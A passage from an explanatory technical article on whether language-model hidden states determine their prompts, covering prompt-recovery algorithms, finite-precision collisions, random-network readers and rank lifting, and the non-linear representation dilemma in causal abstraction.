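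Rounding the hidden states is more dangerous, because it limits how many different states can exist. von Strauss gives a condition for when it is safe, which resembles the earlier guarantee for rounded outputs. If m is the smallest distance between any two states in a finite set, rounding each of their d coordinates to a multiple of δ keeps them all distinct whenever

δ < m/√d.

For Llama-3.1-8B, d is 4,096 and √d is 64, so the condition becomes δ < m/64. This is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that every coordinate has the largest possible rounding error and that the errors of two neighbouring states point towards each other.

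He then rounded the stored hidden states of the Llama and Qwen models. In each layer, he divided the range between plus and minus the largest coordinate into equal steps. With 8 bits there were still no collisions. With 4 bits, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Using the measured distances, he found that the condition held for 8 bits and failed for 4 bits in the layers where collisions appeared.

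With this way of rounding, a 4-bit step is about 13 per cent of the largest coordinate in the layer, so every coordinate below about 7 per cent of the largest becomes zero. If a few coordinates are very large, most of the others become zero. A separate scale for each coordinate would probably have caused fewer collisions.

### Recovering the prompt

Injectivity means that the hidden states determine the prompt, but it doesn't provide a way to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues designed an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this using the model's weights and the hidden states of one layer at every position. The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces that state. Once the first token is known, the state at position 2 identifies the second, and so on. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,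 this takes at most TV trials, and gradients help to choose which tokens to try first.

On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from the hidden states of the smallest GPT-2, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT still works if noise moves each state by less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states at that position. Because the candidates at each step differ only in their last token, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is enough to justify the method at initialisation. Recovering a long prompt from its last state alone is also possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient algorithm for that to future work.

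In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski studied a variant for GPT-2 that first searches among arbitrary vectors and chooses a real token only at the end. It recovered 66.9 per cent of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5 per cent with twice as many search steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Most errors involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. A wrong token leaves a mismatch in the hidden states, so the method can detect its mistakes. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all of the prompts and was at least 27 times faster.

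One possible defence is to add noise to a hidden state before storing or sending it. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained a network that recovered 94 per cent of GPT-2 prompts from clean states. It recovered none after he added Gaussian noise that was largest in the coordinates with the least influence on the model's predictions. But Bell tested 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on single hidden states, and none kept both the predictions moderately accurate and the prompt moderately private.

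### More prompts than hidden states

In finite precision, some prompts must share a last-token state because there are more possible prompts than states. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are 50,257^1,024, or about 2^15,992, prompts of 1,024 tokens. A hidden state of 768 numbers with 16 bits each can take at most 2^12,288 values. On average, each state would therefore correspond to at least about 10^1,115 prompts.

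Such collisions exist for every choice of weights, random or trained. They don't contradict the theorems, which assume real numbers with unlimited digits. The table shows the shortest prompt length at which there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, so at least two prompts must share a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

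| Model | Bits per number | Bits per hidden state | Prompt length that forces a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 32 | 24,576 | 1,574 tokens |
| GPT-2, smallest | 16 | 12,288 | 787 tokens |
| GPT-2, smallest | 4 | 3,072 | 197 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 65,536 | 3,863 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 16,384 | 966 tokens |

GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, few enough that at 32-bit precision the number of possible prompts doesn't force any two to share a hidden state at the last position. Llama-3.1 accepts about 128,000 tokens, far too many for that state to be different for every prompt at 16-bit precision. The hidden states at all positions together have no such limit, because each additional token adds another state.

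Collisions can also occur between prompts much shorter than the length at which they become unavoidable. Von Strauss found 4-bit collisions in Llama between prompts of at most 512 tokens, although a 4-bit state has enough possible values to distinguish all prompts of up to 965 tokens. The coarse rounding caused these collisions.

Almost all the prompts in this count are meaningless strings of tokens. Ordinary English is far more predictable, and a good language model can encode it in roughly 4 or 5 bits per token. A typical text of 1,024 tokens then needs about 5,000 bits, well within the 12,288 bits of a GPT-2 state. The counting argument therefore doesn't show whether any two ordinary texts have the same last-token state at 16-bit precision.

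## Trained readers on random networks: what preserved information makes possible

A reader is a trained function that takes a network's hidden state as its input. Suppose a random network h is injective on some set of inputs. Each hidden state then comes from only one input x, so for any function g of those inputs, we can define a reader r by r(h(x)) = g(x). For example, an untrained transformer almost surely gives different prompts different hidden states, so there is a reader that translates every prompt into French from those states.

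This isn't evidence that the transformer can translate. The argument holds for every g, and the network's weights don't depend on g. The reader could recover the prompt from the hidden states, as SIPIT does, and pass it to a second model that does all the translation.

Such a reader can also be useless in practice. The earlier random map from x to w·x is almost surely injective on the points of the plane with rational coordinates, so some reader recovers the first coordinate of x from the number w·x. But this reader is discontinuous everywhere, because every interval, however short, contains the outputs of points whose first coordinates are far apart. For a deep stack of Gaussian layers, the reader that recovers the input is a matrix, but it needs far more digits than computers normally store. The more useful theorems restrict the reader and address how wide the random network must be.

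### Fitting every labelling with a linear reader

A linear reader computes a weighted sum of the hidden units. Suppose we pass k inputs through a random layer with n units, and let the hidden vectors be the rows of a k × n matrix Z. A reader with weights w outputs Zw. Readers of this kind can fit every possible list of k targets perfectly if and only if Z has rank k, which requires n ≥ k.

If the layer maps two inputs to the same output, two rows of Z are equal and the rank is below k. Full rank therefore implies that the layer is injective on these inputs, but the converse is false. For example, a square linear layer with Gaussian weights is almost surely injective on ℝⁿ, but a linear reader on top of it can compute only linear functions of the input.

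An activation can raise the rank. Take three unit vectors in the plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The second is the sum of the other two, so no linear function of the input gives them the labels 1, −1 and 1. The three units ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₁) turn these vectors into

(1, 0, 0), (1/2, √3/2, 0) and (0, √3/2, 1/2),

which are linearly independent. A reader with weights 1, −√3 and 5 then gives exactly the labels 1, −1 and 1.

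Drago, Bucarelli and colleagues, in *Rank Lifting and Random Non-Linear Maps*, studied this effect for threshold units with Gaussian weights and no biases. They proved that the hidden vectors are linearly independent with high probability once the layer exceeds a width that depends on the input dimension and the smallest angle between inputs. In general, their bound on this width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

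Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, reduced this to linear growth. Suppose the angle between any two of the k inputs lies between θ and π − θ. Then Z has rank k with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

n ≥ (C/θ) · max(k, log(1/δ)),

where C is a universal constant. The input dimension doesn't appear, and the same bound holds for sign units, ReLU and leaky ReLU.

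The proof adds the units one at a time, as the outline of Komlós's theorem added rows. Suppose the columns of Z so far don't span ℝᵏ, and let a be a nonzero vector perpendicular to all of them. A new unit with weight vector g raises the rank if the sum of the terms a_i·φ(x_i·g) isn't zero. With sign units, moving g across the hyperplane perpendicular to one input x_i changes this sum by ±2a_i, so if a_i isn't zero, the sum can't be zero on both sides.

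Becchetti and colleagues choose a small random displacement that crosses exactly one such hyperplane with probability at least θ/(2π). After rescaling, the displaced vector is again a standard Gaussian. When the displacement crosses exactly one hyperplane, at least one of the original and displaced vectors raises the rank, so a single Gaussian unit raises it with probability at least θ/(4π). Each increase in rank therefore takes at most 4π/θ units on average, or about 8,000 units in total for 1,000 nearly perpendicular inputs.

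Telling nearby inputs apart takes more units. If two inputs are 0.1 radians apart, a sign unit gives them different values with probability 0.1/π, or about 3 per cent. It takes 214 units to tell just these two inputs apart with probability 99.9 per cent.

The shortest weight vector that fits the targets y has length at most |y|/σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the tall matrix Zᵀ. If the labels are 1 and −1, the separating hyperplane this vector defines is at least σ_min/√k away from every hidden vector. Full rank alone doesn't limit the size of the reader's weights, because it allows σ_min to be arbitrarily close to zero. For unit inputs, Becchetti and colleagues also give widths that keep σ_min from being too small. Ignoring logarithmic factors, these widths are of order k/θ for sign units and k/θ³ for ReLU. At θ = 0.1, the ReLU guarantee for a stable reader therefore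 requires about a hundred times as many units as the one for exact rank.

A reader that can fit every labelling can also fit random labels, so perfect accuracy on its training inputs is not evidence that the network has organised them usefully.

### Separating two classes

Most tasks need only one labelling, so a hyperplane only has to separate the hidden vectors of the two classes. In *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) proved that two random ReLU layers with Gaussian weights and uniform biases can achieve this for any two bounded sets that are at least δ apart, even if the sets are infinite and intertwined.

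The required widths depend on the Gaussian mean width of each set, which is the average, over Gaussian vectors g, of the largest value of g·x for x in the set. The mean width can be small for data near a low-dimensional surface, even in a high-dimensional space. But the bound on the second layer's width is exponential in a quantity that contains (λ/δ)⁸, where λ is the largest possible bias in the first layer. The theorem requires λ/δ to be at least e, so this factor is at least e⁸, or about 2,981. The result therefore describes how the width scales with the data but can't be used to choose practical layer sizes.

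One layer is enough, as Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, showed. For N points in a ball of radius R in ℝᵈ, let each unit have a uniformly random weight vector of length 1 and a bias between −R and R. The classes are linearly separable with probability at least 1 − η if

n ≥ log(N/η)/p, where p = (δ²/8R²)ᵈ / (8(d − 1)).

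With 100 points, R = δ = 1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, this gives about 75,000 units in three dimensions and 7 × 10¹¹ in ten. A second theorem replaces the dimension in the exponent by a quantity that depends on the Gaussian mean width.

The bound on n depends on the number of points N only through its logarithm. This is consistent with a linear reader needing at least N units to fit every labelling of N points. For every labelling to satisfy the separation condition, all the points must be at least δ apart, and a ball can hold only a limited number of such points. Placing more points in the ball requires a smaller δ, which always keeps the bound on n above N.

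For each point, Ghosal and colleagues look for a unit that is positive at that point and zero at every point of the other class that is no further from the origin. A random unit has this property with probability at least p, so a wide enough layer probably contains one for every point. They then set the reader's weights on these units in order, starting with the point nearest the origin. Each weight must be large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones.

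The weights can grow exponentially, and the guaranteed margin shrinks as they do. In the three-dimensional example it is about 2 × 10^(-170). The actual margin may be much larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a reader in ordinary computer arithmetic could separate the classes.

### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Sutter and colleagues used a more elaborate reader to study causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The test changes an intermediate value in both the algorithm and the network and compares the results.

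In one of their tasks, the input is four vectors, and the correct answer is "true" if the statements x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false, and "false" otherwise. A natural algorithm first evaluates each equality and then compares the two results. Suppose both equalities hold for a base input, so the answer is "true". If we replace the result of the first equality with its value on a second input, called the source, for which x₁ and x₂ differ, the algorithm's answer changes to "false".

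To make the same change in the network, one has to know how the hidden state encodes the first equality. An alignment map φ is an invertible function that turns the hidden state into a new vector of the same size. Some coordinates of this vector are supposed to hold the value in question. The test has four steps:

1. Apply φ to the hidden states of the base and the source.
2. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source's vector into the base's vector.
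3. Apply φ⁻¹ to get a new hidden state.
4. Run the remaining layers from that state.

The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of held-out pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's after the intervention. Researchers train φ to raise IIA while keeping the network's weights fixed. They usually restrict φ to rotations because they assume that networks encode such values linearly. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, so Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without it.

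### Why any algorithm fits

They proved that an alignment map with perfect IIA exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs.
- The map from inputs to hidden states is injective in every layer.
- From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output, with no ties. This is output surjectivity.
- The network has enough layers and units to give each variable of the algorithm a place, in the right order.
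- The network already solves the task.

The case of one variable in one layer shows the main idea. Different inputs have different hidden states by injectivity, and there are only countably many inputs, so φ can map each hidden state to a vector in which each coordinate has a value that no other input has in that position. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input. After the swap, the copied coordinate identifies the source and any other coordinate identifies the base, and together they determine the algorithm's correct answer.

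No input produces this mixed vector directly, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. We choose an unused hidden state from which the network gives the correct answer. Output surjectivity provides a state that gives this answer, and by continuity all nearby states give it too. There are therefore uncountably many states to choose from and only countably many mixed vectors, so we can assign each vector a different state.

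This φ is a lookup table with an entry for every pair of inputs, so a thousand sentences need about a million entries. The table carries out the algorithm, and the remaining layers only turn the chosen state into an output.

To align a network with any one algorithm, it is enough that inputs with different hidden states in the algorithm also have different hidden states in the network. This is a weaker condition than injectivity on all inputs. If two inputs had the same hidden state in the network but required different values of the variable, no alignment map φ could produce both values, because it would receive the same vector for both.

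### Output surjectivity

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, studied a stronger form of the third assumption, that a block can produce every output vector. They proved that a Pre-Norm block, which maps x to x + f(LN(x)), can do this for every continuous branch f.

For a version of LayerNorm with the usual small constant in its denominator, the proof is short. The output of LayerNorm is bounded, so f(LN(x)) never has length above some number M. To produce a target y, we need an x with

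x = y − f(LN(x)).

The right-hand side maps the ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a ball to itself has a fixed point, and here that point solves the equation.

A stack of surjective blocks is surjective, so we can reach every final hidden state from any layer of GPT-2, whatever the weights. The model then scores each token by the dot product of that token's vector with the normalised final state. Suppose the token vectors are random, with 768 coordinates, and the final state points along one of them. That token's score is about 28 standard deviations above zero, while the highest of the other 50,256 scores is typically between 4 and 5. Every token can therefore be the top prediction, and an untrained GPT-2 almost certainly satisfies the third assumption.

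Jiang and Haghtalab also found that softmax attention on its own and two-layer ReLU or GELU networks are not almost always surjective.

Surjectivity holds here on arbitrary vectors, but injectivity holds only on prompts. There are finitely many prompts, so they can't produce every hidden state. An alignment map relies on this, because it creates hidden states that no prompt produces.

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that, for these architectures, training can't eliminate inputs that lead to harmful outputs. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't provide a feasible way to find such inputs. The input vectors it guarantees exist also need not correspond to any text.

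### Untrained networks that pass the test

Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear alignment maps, using networks that are invertible by construction. For the equality task, they tested a small network with three hidden layers of 16 units. Before this network had any training, the most complex map reached an IIA above 80 per cent in the network's first layer, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. They define this layer as a 16 × 16 weight matrix times the input, so at initialisation it is almost surely injective on ℝ¹⁶.

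The experiments also used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is Anna. The proposed algorithm first identifies the giver and then picks the other name. Swapping the value of the giver variable should make the model complete the base sentence with the other name.

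Untrained models with 31 to 410 million parameters all reached a nearly perfect IIA. The two smallest models never learned the task, and their IIA was higher before training than after. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. A linear map did well only on the fully trained model, and its IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

One experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where a, b and c are equalities between pairs of vectors. The researchers trained one network to compute the two "and" terms first, and another to compute the values of b and of "a or c" first. They tested both algorithms on both networks. The table gives the approximate IIA once the networks had computed these intermediate values.

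| Network trained to compute first | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" | the same | 100% | 100% |
| "a and b", "b and c" | b, "a or c" | 75% | nearly 100% |
| b, "a or c" | the same | 100% | 100% |
| b, "a or c" | "a and b", "b and c" | 65% | 100% |

The linear maps identified the correct algorithm in both cases, while the non-linear maps couldn't distinguish the two.

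### What the theorem does not explain

The fifth assumption fails for untrained networks, since they don't solve the task, but the construction above still works when the base and source inputs differ. The swap then creates a mixed vector, and φ⁻¹ can send it to any unused state. A network can therefore fail the task on every ordinary input and still have perfect IIA on pairs of different inputs. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, and the network gives its usual answer, which an alignment map can't correct.

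The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the map, or that the map will work on new inputs. One of the proposed algorithms for the equality task stores the whole vector x₁ as its intermediate value. For this algorithm, the non-linear maps' IIA stayed near 50 per cent even on a trained network. On the training pairs themselves, IIA was at most 55 per cent with 1.28 million pairs, but exceeded 99 per cent with only 1,000.

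The hidden states still contained the information. Among 1.28 million random inputs, Sutter and colleagues found no two with the same hidden state, and they repeated the check with ten random seeds. But inputs with the same truth values for both equalities could have extremely close hidden states. In the third layer, the smallest distance between the states of inputs with the same answer was about 0.0003, compared with 0.09 for inputs with different answers. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the maps lacked the capacity to separate states this close.

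In the Pythia experiments, the learned maps worked on new sentences, but the same names appeared in the training and test sentences. With separate sets of names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear one did reasonably well.

A likely reason is that an untrained model gives each name an unrelated random vector, so a map trained on some names has learned nothing about the others. Training the model can give names shared features, which a map can then use for names it wasn't trained on. High IIA on an untrained model therefore partly reflects the map's memorisation of particular names, which testing on new names exposes.

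Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. Allowing only linear maps may miss values the network encodes in other ways, but with no restriction almost any algorithm fits the network. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general solution. Earlier researchers faced a similar choice with probes, which are readers trained to predict a property of the input from the hidden state. Their proposals included measuring how much a probe can memorise and weighing its accuracy against its complexity.

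### Are linear maps safe?

One response is to keep the linear restriction until there is evidence against it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no one had found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Some features need several dimensions, but this is compatible with a linear map. However, small recurrent networks have clearly non-linear encodings, so the restriction isn't safe for every network.

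Even linear maps can find an algorithm that the network doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model with an extra unit that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. A separate direction in the hidden state determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

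A small calculation shows how a linear map can connect the two. Let s be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and let the model predict "is" when a second coordinate t is negative and "are" when it is positive. Define the alignment map by

p = s and q = t − s.

Its inverse is s = p and t = q + p. For "the man", with s = −1 and t = −1, we get p = −1 and q = 0. If we copy p = 1 from a sentence about a woman and map back, we get t = 1, so the model now predicts "are". The swap suggests that gender controls the verb, although the connection exists only in the alignment map.

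Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs, another controls the output, and the separation is large enough. These conditions are linear counterparts of injectivity and output surjectivity. Under stricter conditions, the map can be a rotation.

They then found such features in trained models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for the "carry the one" step in adding two-digit numbers. Rotations couldn't align this step, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could. When they removed those two dimensions from the hidden state, the model's accuracy on additions fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, whereas removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1 per cent on average. The drop of only 0.3 percentage points suggests that the model barely relies on this feature to add, although it may have compensated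 for the loss.
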